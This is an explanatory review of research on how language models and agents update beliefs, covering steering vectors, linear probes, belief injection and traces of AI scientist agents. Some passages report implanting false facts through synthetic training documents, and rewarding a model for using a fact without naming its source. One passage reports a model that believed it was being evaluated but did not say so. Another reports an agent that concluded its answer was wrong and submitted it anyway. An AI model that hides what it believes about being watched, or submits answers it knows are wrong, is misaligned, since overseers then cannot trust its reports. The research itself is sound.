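A failure to detect updating is not evidence that a model doesn't update. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) that a non-significant difference can mean either that there is no meaningful effect or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. They recommend an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses the largest effect that would count as negligible, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. At the usual 5% error rate, the 90%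 confidence interval for the effect must lie entirely within the negligible range.

The bound for an agent could be based on how much evidence it will receive in use. If it will receive at most a few hundred observations, a developer might call it stuck when its belief is worth more than 1,000 observations. With sixteen new tosses, S would then have to be below 0.016. The first design in the table can't support that claim, because its 90% interval extends to 0.033. The last design can, because it has more new tosses, which raises the threshold to 0.064, and its interval extends only to 0.008.

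Li and colleagues label a belief "not revised" if the interval for S includes zero or the weight exceeds 1,000. The label therefore covers cases with very different support. The rate Llama was told easily passes a threshold of 1,000, but for Qwen3.5-122B's response to an instruction under the next-toss question, the lower limit on the weight is only 327. Elsewhere, the researchers use equivalence tests, with tolerances based on how much answers change when they reword the same evidence. For Llama's next-item predictions, the tolerance is a slope of 0.07. If a developer applied that tolerance over sixteen tosses, a belief with a weight of a little over 200 would count as not updating.

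A model can also update detectably but too little to matter. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that an effect can be statistically different from zero yet small enough to count as negligible. An S of 0.003, give or take 0.001, would be an example, and would mean a belief is worth about 5,000 tosses. If only excessive updating would refute the claim, a test against the upper bound is enough, but a lower bound also catches models whose predictions move the wrong way, as Gemma-3-12B's next-item predictions did. Tighter bounds require larger samples. In Lakens's table for comparing two groups, halving the bound from 0.2 to 0.1 standard deviations raises the required sample from 429 to 1,713 per group.

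No finite experiment can distinguish a dogmatic prior, which never updates, from a prior worth a billion data points. The difference has no practical effect for an agent that will see only a few hundred observations.

### Beliefs written into the activations

Li and colleagues also tried to set a model's belief by changing its activations directly. They averaged the activations after records with 75% heads, subtracted the average after records with 25% heads, and used the difference as a steering vector. They added this vector once, near the end of a sixteen-toss record, to make the model predict as if it had read a different record.

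In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this shifted the next-item prediction at least about as much as a real change in the record would have. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the shift remained in Llama and at most 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% in Llama and 43% in Qwen when the difference came from real records. A passage of the same length about a town library left the shift in place, so the drop came from the new tosses rather than the added distance.

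The steered belief persisted in Qwen3.8-27B, where between 34% and 61% of the shift remained after sixteen tosses, compared with 29% for real records. Three quarters of this model's layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back at all the earlier text. That design might explain the difference, but there was no comparable model without it to test.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied a vector that acts throughout, not just once. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from an unusual persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how often it answered a new question in the same way. They propose that steering and examples add up on the scale of log-odds:

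log-odds of the persona = b + s + g × N^(1 − d)

Here b is the model's starting log-odds, s is the effect of steering, N is the number of examples, and g and d describe how evidence accumulates. Under Bayes' rule with equally informative examples, d would be zero and each example would add the same amount. In the paper's fits, later examples add less. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average answers at steering strengths left out of the fit.

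Suppose b is −6, g is 1 and d is one half. Without steering, the persona's probability passes 50% after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 cancels the −6. A steering effect of +2 reduces this to 16 examples, and an effect of −2 raises it to 64. The unsteered model gives the persona a probability of 5% after 9 examples and 95% after 81. The model could look stuck during the first few examples even though its log-odds were rising steadily.

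On this account, continuous steering acts like a change in the prior, which enough evidence can outweigh. Li and colleagues found a constant shift of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B when they applied their own vector continuously. In Qwen3.8-27B the shift grew as new tosses arrived, and in Qwen3-8B continuous steering cut the response to new tosses from 0.67 to 0.10. Bigelow and colleagues also report that their pattern no longer holds when steering is too strong, and that steering had no clear effect in some models. Steering could therefore make a deployed agent seem unresponsive to evidence, so an operator who uses it should switch it off before testing the agent.

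### Re-reading the evidence

A person who has seen many tosses might remember a rate and roughly how much evidence supports it. Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no such record and instead estimate the rate again from the visible text each time they answer. The weight they give the evidence therefore depends on what they extract from the text each time, which is affected by both the wording of the evidence and the question.

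The researchers tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by hiding the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything after the record. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so those 16 could still have carried a stored tally. But the record's influence on the current prediction fell to 34% of its previous level, and its weight fell to 29%. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a separate store of weight, because content and weight fell together.

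Attempts to transfer weight alone also failed. The researchers took the average difference in activations between records of 64 and 8 tosses and added it to the activations for a short record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record was still worth only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a real long one. Copying activations from the end of a long record into a short one didn't raise the weight either.

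The effect of reasoning fits the same account, since a written total gives the model a number to read. But predictions made before the larger models were tested had mixed success. The predictions about what sets the weight held in five of six cases, but those about the form this would take, such as whether a summary's weight would lag behind its count, held in only three of the eight cases the researchers could evaluate.

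### Facts that models defend

A model's beliefs can come from training as well as from the prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and tested how firmly the models believed them. One method put a persuasive text in the prompt, and another trained the model on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true.

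In ordinary tasks, both methods worked about equally well for most facts. For example, a model asked to program a smart oven would use the false temperature. But when the researchers told a model that it might hold a false belief and should reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact over several turns, the prompted models often gave up the belief. The trained models mostly kept it, except for facts that blatantly contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the trained beliefs.

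As with the coin records, models that gave the same answer went on to behave differently. But Slocum and colleagues' challenges can't show how many observations a belief is worth, because nobody knows how much an argument about cakes should change the odds. A prompted model that changes its answer may also be complying with the request to doubt itself rather than responding to evidence. Firmness counts as a success in these experiments only because the researchers wanted to implant the fact. The trained model would be much closer to a stuck agent for a user who showed it correct evidence about ovens.

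In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the two methods. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to accept false facts placed in a special part of its prompt. On some reasoning tasks, it used new facts nearly as often as a model trained separately on each one, but it gave them up more readily when a user questioned its answers. Further training that rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning its source made it keep the facts more often when questioned. Sutradhar and Roger caution that this reward was close to their measure of belief, so higher scores might not mean deeper belief.

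### What coin tosses leave untested

Coin tosses allow an exact measurement because the numbers of heads and tails contain everything relevant in the record. Most evidence an agent meets doesn't reduce to counts. The agent has to judge how strongly a report or an experiment supports a claim, and sometimes the right explanation is one it hasn't considered. The prompts also state that the coin's rate of heads is fixed, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can recognize that old evidence is out of date.

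*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses evidence closer to the ordinary kind. It gives models up to sixteen short pieces of scientific evidence and measures how far each model's log-odds move from its starting belief. On average, every model moved toward the truth, but the most responsive one, a version of Qwen3 without reasoning, also had the worst Brier score. There is no exact standard for how far each piece of evidence should move a belief, so a large response may be an overreaction.

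In the coin experiments, the model also receives new tosses regardless of how it answers, so a finite weight doesn't show that an agent would seek out off-path evidence. The experiments don't require the model to act on its estimate, either.

The measured weights also apply only to beliefs set through the prompt or the activations. To extend the method to beliefs set by training, Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning two models until they give the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability. Giving both models the same contrary tosses would then show whether they revise that prediction at the same rate.

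## A flight recommender: reading beliefs from a model's activations

A travel assistant that has to learn what a customer likes sees only which flights the customer picks, and those choices can't be summed up in two counts the way coin tosses can. Qiu, Sha and colleagues turned this task into a test that still has an exact Bayesian solution in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). A second team later searched the activations of the same models for the beliefs behind their recommendations.

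### Five rounds with a hidden preference

In each round, a language model receives the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommends one to a simulated user. The user then names the flight they prefer. Users score a flight by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding the results. The weights can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so a user with −1 on price strongly prefers cheap flights. Four features with five possible weights give 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who has no preferences.

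A program called the Bayesian Assistant computes the exact solution. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after every choice. If three flights differ only in price and the user takes the cheapest, the program can rule out the 250 users who like high prices. After each round, the researchers tested every assistant on 100 new sets of flights without giving feedback. The table shows how often each assistant picked the user's favorite. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

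| | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Extending the conversation from five rounds to 30 brought no meaningful improvement, which suggests that the models' flat results weren't just due to slow learning. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help either. A slow learner should also update more after an informative choice, such as one between flights that differ in a single feature, than after an ambiguous one, but Gemma 2 9B didn't. These are older models, though, and none was trained to reason at length, unlike the models that calculated exact posteriors in *From Prompts to Posteriors*.

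The same models looked much better when 500 real people played the user. They predicted people's choices well after a single round, but further rounds did not improve their predictions. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to people's predictable tastes. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), two of the researchers write that untrained models often fall back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model using that rule would do well with ordinary customers but not with the simulated users, because as many of them like high prices as low ones.

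### Learning from a teacher that guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained the three smallest models on ten conversations per user. In one version, the assistant always recommended the user's true favorite. In the other, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds.

Models did better when trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which were sometimes wrong, than when trained on the true answers. After five rounds, Gemma reached 76% with the guesses and 61% with the true answers. The figures were 75% and 62% for Llama, and 68% and 53% for Qwen. Models trained on the guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time.

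In theory, training on true answers should also move a model toward Bayesian predictions, as in memory-based meta-learning. But the true answer in the first round depends on preferences the model has had no chance to observe, so it is a noisy training target. The Bayesian Assistant's guess is less noisy because it depends only on evidence in the text. With just ten conversations per user, that difference probably mattered a lot.

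The training carried over to tasks the models had not practiced. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at choosing real products in a simulated web shop. These gains show that the original model could learn to use evidence and make it unlikely that the trained model had only memorized facts about flights. They don't show whether the trained model forms a belief about the user and chooses on that basis.

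### How a linear probe works

Answering that question requires a way to read beliefs from activations, and the usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers run the model on many inputs and save its activations at one place, for example in layer 20 at the last word of the user's reply. (A layer is one of the successive stages of computation in the network.) They label each saved list of numbers h with the belief b that Bayes' rule prescribes for that input. They then look for the weights W and constants c that make the following as accurate as possible:

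b ≈ W × h + c

Training the probe does not change the network. The researchers score the probe on inputs it was not trained on, often with R², the share of the variation in beliefs that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average belief scores 0.

A probe's accuracy can depend on whether the activations are read before or after the agent reasons. In the maze experiment of Okcu and colleagues, probes correctly identified whether the agent held the key in 100% of cases before reasoning and 89.5% afterward. Accuracy for the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, where chance was 2.6%. But before reasoning, the probe's best guess was within one step of the true position 95.5% of the time, so a probe that scores low on exact position can still give a fairly good estimate.

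High scores can also mislead, because the probe may do the computation itself. Suppose a network stores ten coin tosses separately as ones and zeros and never counts the heads. A linear probe can still calculate the rate of heads perfectly by giving every toss the same weight and adding them up. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a control task with arbitrary labels, or on a network that never learned the real task. If the probe still does well, its score is weak evidence about the original network. Mikulik and colleagues encountered this problem when the states of untrained networks translated surprisingly well into Bayesian ones.

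A probe can score nearly as high on a control model that hasn't learned what the probe is meant to detect. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text whose style depended on eight hidden states that followed one another by a rule. A comparison model had seen the same eight states just as often but had not learned the rule. The probe's R² was about 0.08 higher for the first model, and only that difference is evidence that the model had learned how one state leads to the next.

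A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. A network may infer a user's preferences but choose a flight without using them, and the probe would score the same as if the choice depended on them. Only an activation intervention can show whether it does.

Finally, the probe may track something in the input that usually correlates with the belief. The latest choice of a user who dislikes high prices is often the cheapest flight, so a probe could score well by detecting that choice. Researchers can test for this by presenting the same choices in a different order, which should leave the final belief unchanged, or by replacing some choices with random ones, which should make the belief less certain.

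### Four requirements for a Bayesian recommender

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to Qiu's models, mainly Gemma. They require a Bayesian decision maker to behave like one, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, act on those beliefs, and compute its choice from them correctly.

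The table compares the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses with the one trained on true answers. Here the prior is the belief after four rounds and the posterior is the belief after five. Divergence measures how far the decoded belief is from the Bayesian Assistant's, and is zero if they match.

| | Trained on the Assistant's guesses | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matches the Assistant's | 0.84 | 0.69 |
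| Divergence of decoded prior | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Divergence of decoded posterior | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Follows an injected belief (0.5 = never changes) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Match when an exact formula uses the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The guess-trained model also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice. The answer-trained model gave them 48% and 26%. The guess-trained model's uncertainty about which flight to recommend correlated with the Bayesian Assistant's at 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the answer-trained model.

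Beliefs became readable in both trained models between layers 15 and 25 of 42. Probes on both models did clearly better than a uniform guess, which gives every possible weight the same probability and would have a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77 for the prior, depending on the feature. Probes on the original Gemma stayed close to the uniform guess, so the probes on the trained models were probably not computing the beliefs entirely by themselves. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that control tasks also supported the probes.

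Changing the order of the evidence left the decoded beliefs as accurate as before, so the probes were not just reading the latest choice. The test with random choices is less convincing. The decoded beliefs stayed far too certain, and the guess-trained model's divergence rose to 0.52 with one random choice and 0.58 with three. The researchers suspect this happened because they trained the probes only on consistent users. When they flattened the decoded beliefs with a single scaling factor, the divergence dropped below 0.1. But the correct beliefs are also flatter when choices are random, and strong flattening makes almost any belief nearly flat. The correction therefore can't show that the model had detected the noise.

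### Injecting a belief

To test whether the models use their beliefs, the researchers replaced those beliefs by altering the models' activations. For each feature and direction of preference, such as a liking for long flights, they averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant's belief leaned furthest that way. They mixed this average half and half with the model's own activations in eight consecutive layers, starting at the user's fourth reply and continuing for 32 tokens.

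With the same artificial belief, the Bayesian Assistant changes its recommendation in 31% to 38% of the 624 test conversations, depending on the feature. A model that uses its belief should make the same switch in those conversations and keep its recommendation in the others. The score averages the accuracy in the two groups, so a model that never changes its recommendation gets 0.5.

At layers 18 to 25, the guess-trained model scored 0.77. A random vector of the same size hardly changed any recommendations, so the effect came from the content of the injected belief rather than from disturbing the activations. In the highest layers, the injection no longer worked even though a probe could still read the belief there, presumably because the model had already used it.

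Smaller edits had much less effect. In preliminary tests on one feature, an edit to one layer at four tokens switched only 16% of the recommendations that should have switched, even when it fully replaced the activations. The edit the researchers chose switched 82%. This supports Okcu and colleagues' caution about their own failed edits in the maze experiment.

The researchers also blocked parts of the guess-trained model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier text. When the model had to combine all the earlier choices at once in the final round, its match with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68. When each round could use only the one before, as if the model were carrying a running belief forward, the match fell to 0.56. So the model seems to rely more on going back over the evidence than on updating a stored belief, as the coin-toss models also appeared to do.

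The answer-trained model scored only 0.52 when the researchers injected a belief, and they conclude that it does not use its encoded beliefs. That conclusion may be too strong, because they had chosen the layers, tokens and strength of the edit to suit the guess-trained model. The effect of the injection also depends on the model family. It was smaller in the guess-trained Llama and almost absent in the guess-trained Qwen, although both matched the Bayesian Assistant more often than their answer-trained counterparts did.

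### Beliefs that hold more than the choices use

For the last requirement, the researchers bypassed each model's own decision step by decoding its belief about the four features and putting that belief into the formula the Bayesian Assistant uses to pick a flight. The guess-trained model gained only 0.02, so it was already choosing about as well as its beliefs allowed. The answer-trained model gained 0.09, so it had not been making full use of the information about the user in its activations.

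This accounts for nearly half of the difference between the two models, which are 0.15 apart when they choose for themselves and 0.08 apart when the formula chooses for them. Poorer beliefs explain most of what remains. Swapping beliefs between the models gave a similar result. Injecting a belief from the guess-trained model raised the other model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, still well short of 0.77.

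The answer-trained model is therefore a mild case of an agent whose beliefs have changed more than its actions. More rounds with the user would improve its beliefs but would not remove the loss that occurs when it turns them into a choice. A developer could train that step or have a program do it. However, the loss may occur even though the model uses its beliefs. The formula receives each flight's exact features, while the model has to work them out from text, and Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that noise in how it represents the flights causes part of the loss. In Qwen, the formula helped the two models about equally, by 0.07 and 0.06, so the training signal does not always affect how much the formula helps.

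People without access to a model's activations can run a rough version of the same test by asking the model about its beliefs. Qiu and colleagues had the user ask the model, for example, to rate how much the user cared about price on a scale of 1 to 5. Putting the model's answers into the Bayesian Assistant's formula generally gave better recommendations than asking the model to choose a flight.

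Across individual conversations, a more accurate decoded belief did not predict better behavior, which seems to contradict the idea that beliefs matter. Tsvilodub and colleagues used regressions to explain how far each model's choice probabilities were from the Bayesian Assistant's. A regression using the decoded choice probabilities accounted for 46% of the variation, while one using the decoded belief accounted for 2%, and the belief itself had no detectable effect.

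The choice depends on the flights as well as the belief. Suppose a user cares only about price, and three flights are priced at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that estimates the user's weight on price at −0.2 picks the same flight as one that estimates it at −0.9. But if two flights score almost the same, even a very accurate belief may not prevent a mistake. Both models made more mistakes when the Bayesian Assistant had no clear favorite. A model's choices can therefore depend on its belief, as the injections showed, even though the belief's accuracy in a particular conversation is a poor predictor of whether the next choice will be right.

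### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Other researchers have looked for beliefs about hidden variables simpler than flight preferences, using sequences from a hidden Markov model. Such a model is a source that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the source's rules can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols seen so far. With three states, this belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

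*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three observers make the same prediction for the next bit but hold different beliefs, so the prediction alone doesn't reveal the belief. A source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who has seen nothing gives the next bit an even chance of being 0 or 1. An observer who joins the sequence and sees 0 followed by 1 also gives even chances, but knows that the next bit is random and that a 0 will follow it. An observer who sees 1 followed by 0 gives even chances too, but expects either 0 and then 1, or 1 and then a random bit.

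The team trained small networks, of the kind used in language models, to predict such sequences and fitted linear probes to their activations. For one source, the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal in the triangle, and the probe recovered that fractal from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer. When the team shuffled the labels among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point in the center. The fractal also appeared only gradually during training, so it was not a by-product of the network's design.

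In a second source, many different beliefs lead to the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between beliefs in the network's activations matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for differences between next-symbol predictions. The activations therefore contained distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next symbol. These distinctions were missing from the last layer, and the probe could recover them only from all the layers together.

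Those networks had trained on the same sources they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions stopped improving after about 5,000 to 10,000 letters. The team trained probes on 1,000 positions near the end of each sequence and tested them on 4,000 others. The best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled or random beliefs gave extremely low scores.

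Another control tested whether the probes were tracking only recent letters. The researchers made sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it, then checked how well activations from these sequences predicted the beliefs of an ideal observer of the full source. For most sources, activations from real sequences did better once the beliefs drew on enough letters. But the simplified sequences still gave surprisingly high scores in three of the four families of sources, so a high R² alone would have exaggerated the evidence. The difference in R² between real and simplified sequences is the better measure.

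Interventions gave more direct support. When the researchers replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions with those from another sequence, the models' predictions shifted to fit the new beliefs. Substituting random beliefs did not have this effect. But each belief includes a prediction of the next letter, and that part could have caused the shift. The researchers could change the rest of the belief and detect the change in later layers, but they did not establish whether it affected predictions further ahead.

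As with the answer-trained recommender, the activations of Qwen3.5-9B contained information that its output didn't use. The model's predictions were typically as good as those of a program that looks only at the last three to five letters, but predictions decoded from its activations were usually better. Someone who judged the model by its output would have underestimated how much of the history it was tracking.

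### What further training leaves behind

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, which can break the link between its beliefs and its choices. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied how this happens. They trained small networks on sequences with two hidden variables, then trained them further on a task in which the reward depended on only one. They then checked whether a probe could still read the other variable, whether the network's decisions still depended on it, and how much of the variation in the activations it accounted for.

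To measure how much decisions depend on the belief about the second variable, they swapped pairs of histories that were equivalent for the reward but implied different beliefs about that variable. If the decision changes, the network is using that belief. After a network was trained on a demonstrator's answers, a probe could still read the part of the belief that affects the next symbol at 0.98 of the original level, but the second variable's influence on decisions had dropped to 0.15 of its original level. A network trained using reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions earned the same reward, and the second variable kept its full influence (1.00).

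The network whose decisions no longer used the belief was not making an error, because many answers earned the same reward and the demonstrator chose among them without regard to the second variable. But this would be a problem if the network later faced a task that depended on that variable, because evidence would keep changing the belief without changing the decision.

The network rarely lost the information. Loss took 50,000 training steps with strong pressure to shrink the network's weights, and it affected only distinctions that neither the reward nor the next symbol depended on. More often, the belief stayed readable but accounted for a much smaller share of the variation in the activations. This can slow training if a developer later wants the network to use the belief again. Once the share had fallen by a factor of 200, a new decision step took as long to train as it would on an untrained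 network, even though a probe could still read the belief.

Li and colleagues also compared three released Qwen models with the same models before this further training, and found that the R² of the belief probes changed by at most 0.05. So for ordinary language models, a probe that works equally well before and after fine-tuning does not guarantee that the model still acts on what the probe reads.

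### What each explanation predicts inside the network

A researcher could use these methods to separate the five explanations for why an agent keeps choosing option A even though A keeps failing. They would train a probe for the agent's belief about A, track the probe's reading as the failures accumulate, and then inject the belief that A is bad.

| Explanation | Decoded belief as failures accumulate | Choice after the injection |
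|---|---|---|
| Fixed heuristic with no belief behind it | Nothing beyond what the controls show | Stays with A |
| Dogmatic prior | Stays put, or moves only among the possibilities the prior allows | Switches |
| Strong prior | Moves slowly, as far as Bayes' rule requires | Switches |
| Discounted evidence | Moves less than the evidence requires | Switches |
| Belief moves, action does not | Falls as it should | Stays with A |

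The original Gemma fits the first row best. Probes found almost no belief about the user. When Tsvilodub and colleagues injected the guess-trained model's belief in the two features they tried, the model scored 0.52, about the same as if it had never changed a recommendation. These results are stronger evidence for a fixed heuristic than the flat accuracy scores, which a dogmatic prior could also have produced. They aren't conclusive, since a linear probe can miss a belief that the network stores in a more complicated form.

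A strong prior and discounted evidence can produce identical readings as well as identical answers. To separate them, a researcher could train another probe for the strength of each piece of evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried something similar, using the change in activations between two rounds to predict the size of the correct update, and got a correlation of 0.59 in the guess-trained model. If an agent registers a failure at full strength but its belief barely moves, it discounts the failure after registering it. If it does so because it distrusts the source, raising the network's estimate of the source's reliability should make the belief move further.

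The researcher needs a different probe for an agent whose dogmatic prior keeps it from exploring. Its belief about A can be perfectly accurate, so the researcher has to read what it expects from B. That expectation should stay low as long as the agent avoids B, and injecting a higher one should make the agent try B.

The injection tests whether a belief drives the agent's choice, but not how firmly the agent holds that belief. Li and colleagues found with coin tosses that a steering vector can install an answer without the weight of the evidence that would normally support it.

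Nobody has checked the whole table against agents with known faults, and the flight models cover only the first and last rows. The agent that followed the anti-expert would be another good test case. If a probe could detect the belief "this partner is bad" after several lost points while the agent kept following the partner, the fault would be in how the agent acts on its beliefs. If the probe's reading never changed, injecting the belief that the partner was bad would help show whether the agent was certain about its partners or was following them by a fixed rule.

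### When nobody knows the right belief

All these probes need correct beliefs as training labels, but nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for most of what a deployed agent does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that needs no labels. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

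The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A description can also mention a belief that the model never uses, so interventions are still needed.

Anthropic's interpretability team now works more on detecting problems that a model does not put into words, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down (*Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey, 2026). Their written reasoning may therefore become a less complete record of what they believe. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect activations directly.

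## Research and household agents: noticing evidence without acting on it

Researchers could calculate the correct beliefs for the flight recommender, but they can't for an agent that is identifying an unknown compound or searching a house for a knife. They instead check simpler things, such as whether the agent used a result at all, or whether its answer changes when the evidence does.

### Coding the traces of AI scientists

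An agent's trace is the log of what it wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while others required the agent to discover something hidden, such as which ions a solution contained. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, all of which now have stronger successors.

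The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of the traces, 20 messages at a time. It first labeled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on. It then linked related steps, such as a result to the judgment it informed, or a hypothesis to its revised version. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for patterns.

| Pattern | What counts | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
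| Ignored evidence | At least one result that the agent never used | 68% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis with no test linked to it | 53% |
| Unrevised beliefs | No revised hypothesis anywhere in the trace | 71% |
| Revision after refutation | Evidence that led to a new hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The first figure, 68%, is the share of traces in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent had a 5% chance of overlooking each result, a trace with 20 results would have a 64% chance of being counted. The coding rules also treated every tool output as evidence, even after a routine step such as copying a file. This may be why the rate was higher in procedural tasks (82%) than in tasks that required discovery (60%), even though discovery depends more on using evidence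 well.

The 71% figure includes agents that had nothing to revise because their first hypothesis was right. It may also include revisions that the coding model missed. The model was told to leave out links it was unsure of, and it could easily miss a link between distant messages. Experts agreed with 95.7% of its annotations in 25 traces, but they were mainly checking labels and links it had already made. Ignored evidence and unrevised beliefs are defined by missing links, so the experts' agreement is weaker evidence that the model coded those correctly.

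Contradictions that the agent never resolved are more telling. They appeared in 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of gpt-oss-120b's. Results for individual models need some caution because the paper reports them inconsistently. In its table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after refutation in 41% of traces, but the accompanying text gives 4%.

### A directory mistaken for a file

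In one of the traces, GPT-4o was simulating eight silicon atoms and needed a file that described the forces between them. It listed the available files and mistook a directory called SW for the one it needed, and the simulation failed. After three errors and rewrites, another run ended with a message that all eight atoms had been lost. GPT-4o suggested that it had heated the atoms too quickly. Ríos-García and colleagues count six hypotheses and no revisions in the trace, and present it as an example of fixed belief.

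But by the time the atoms were lost, the agent's script pointed to SW/Si.sw, a file inside the directory. The agent had corrected the path without writing that its earlier belief was wrong. The coding rules may have hidden this correction, because they did not count a corrected typo in a tool call as a new hypothesis. Here the agent had changed its actions in response to evidence without a change in its coded beliefs.

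When Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify a molecule from its spectra, it simulated the spectrum of its favored candidate, an isopropyl ester. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed only three. The agent correctly concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester," but still submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that simulations can contain errors.

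### Editing the evidence

A trace from a single run is not enough to tell whether the answer came from the data. Zhang and Li (2026) show in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that, for any trace and answer, two agents could produce the same trace and answer from the original data but respond differently if the data changed. An experimenter has to change the data to tell them apart.

Zhang and Li did this for 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with data from published research. They first chose a statistic that determines which answer the data support, then edited the data files and recalculated the statistic to check each edit. For example, one question asks which gene marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The original data support PECAM1.

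| Version | Edit | Response that follows the data |
|---|---|---|
| Null | Shuffle the cells and genes, and rename identifiers | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawal | Delete PECAM1 | Say that the data cannot decide |
| Reversal | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 | PAX7 |

Each run started from scratch without web access, so the agent could not compare versions. The main results come from Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, with three runs per version. GPT-5.6 models behaved similarly.

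Null edits left the answer unchanged 98% of the time, the same rate as when an agent repeated a question with the original data. The changes that followed other edits were therefore not just random variation.

When the researchers withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the available credit for the original answers. The agents said in only 35% of runs that the data were inconclusive, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Sonnet 5 followed the reversed evidence least often, at 52%, and Haiku 4.5 most often, at 72%. These rates are imprecise because the test had only 18 questions, and the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is 39% to 80%.

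Comparing an agent's answers across versions of the file shows whether it tracks the data or recalls the answer. Both kinds of agent say PECAM1 when they receive the original file, but only the agent that tracks the data switches to PAX7 after the swap. An experimenter needs both the swap and the deletion because an agent can reach the right answer by elimination. The other three options are well-known markers of other cells, so an agent can pick PECAM1 even after someone has deleted it from the file. That same agent may still switch to PAX7 after the swap.

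All 16 runs on this question, across every agent tested, were correct with the original data. Three responded properly to both edits. Two kept PECAM1 after the deletion but followed the swap, as an agent would if it were eliminating options. The other eleven answered PECAM1 every time. Over all 18 questions, the Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% without it. They answered correctly and also responded to both edits in only 41% of cases.

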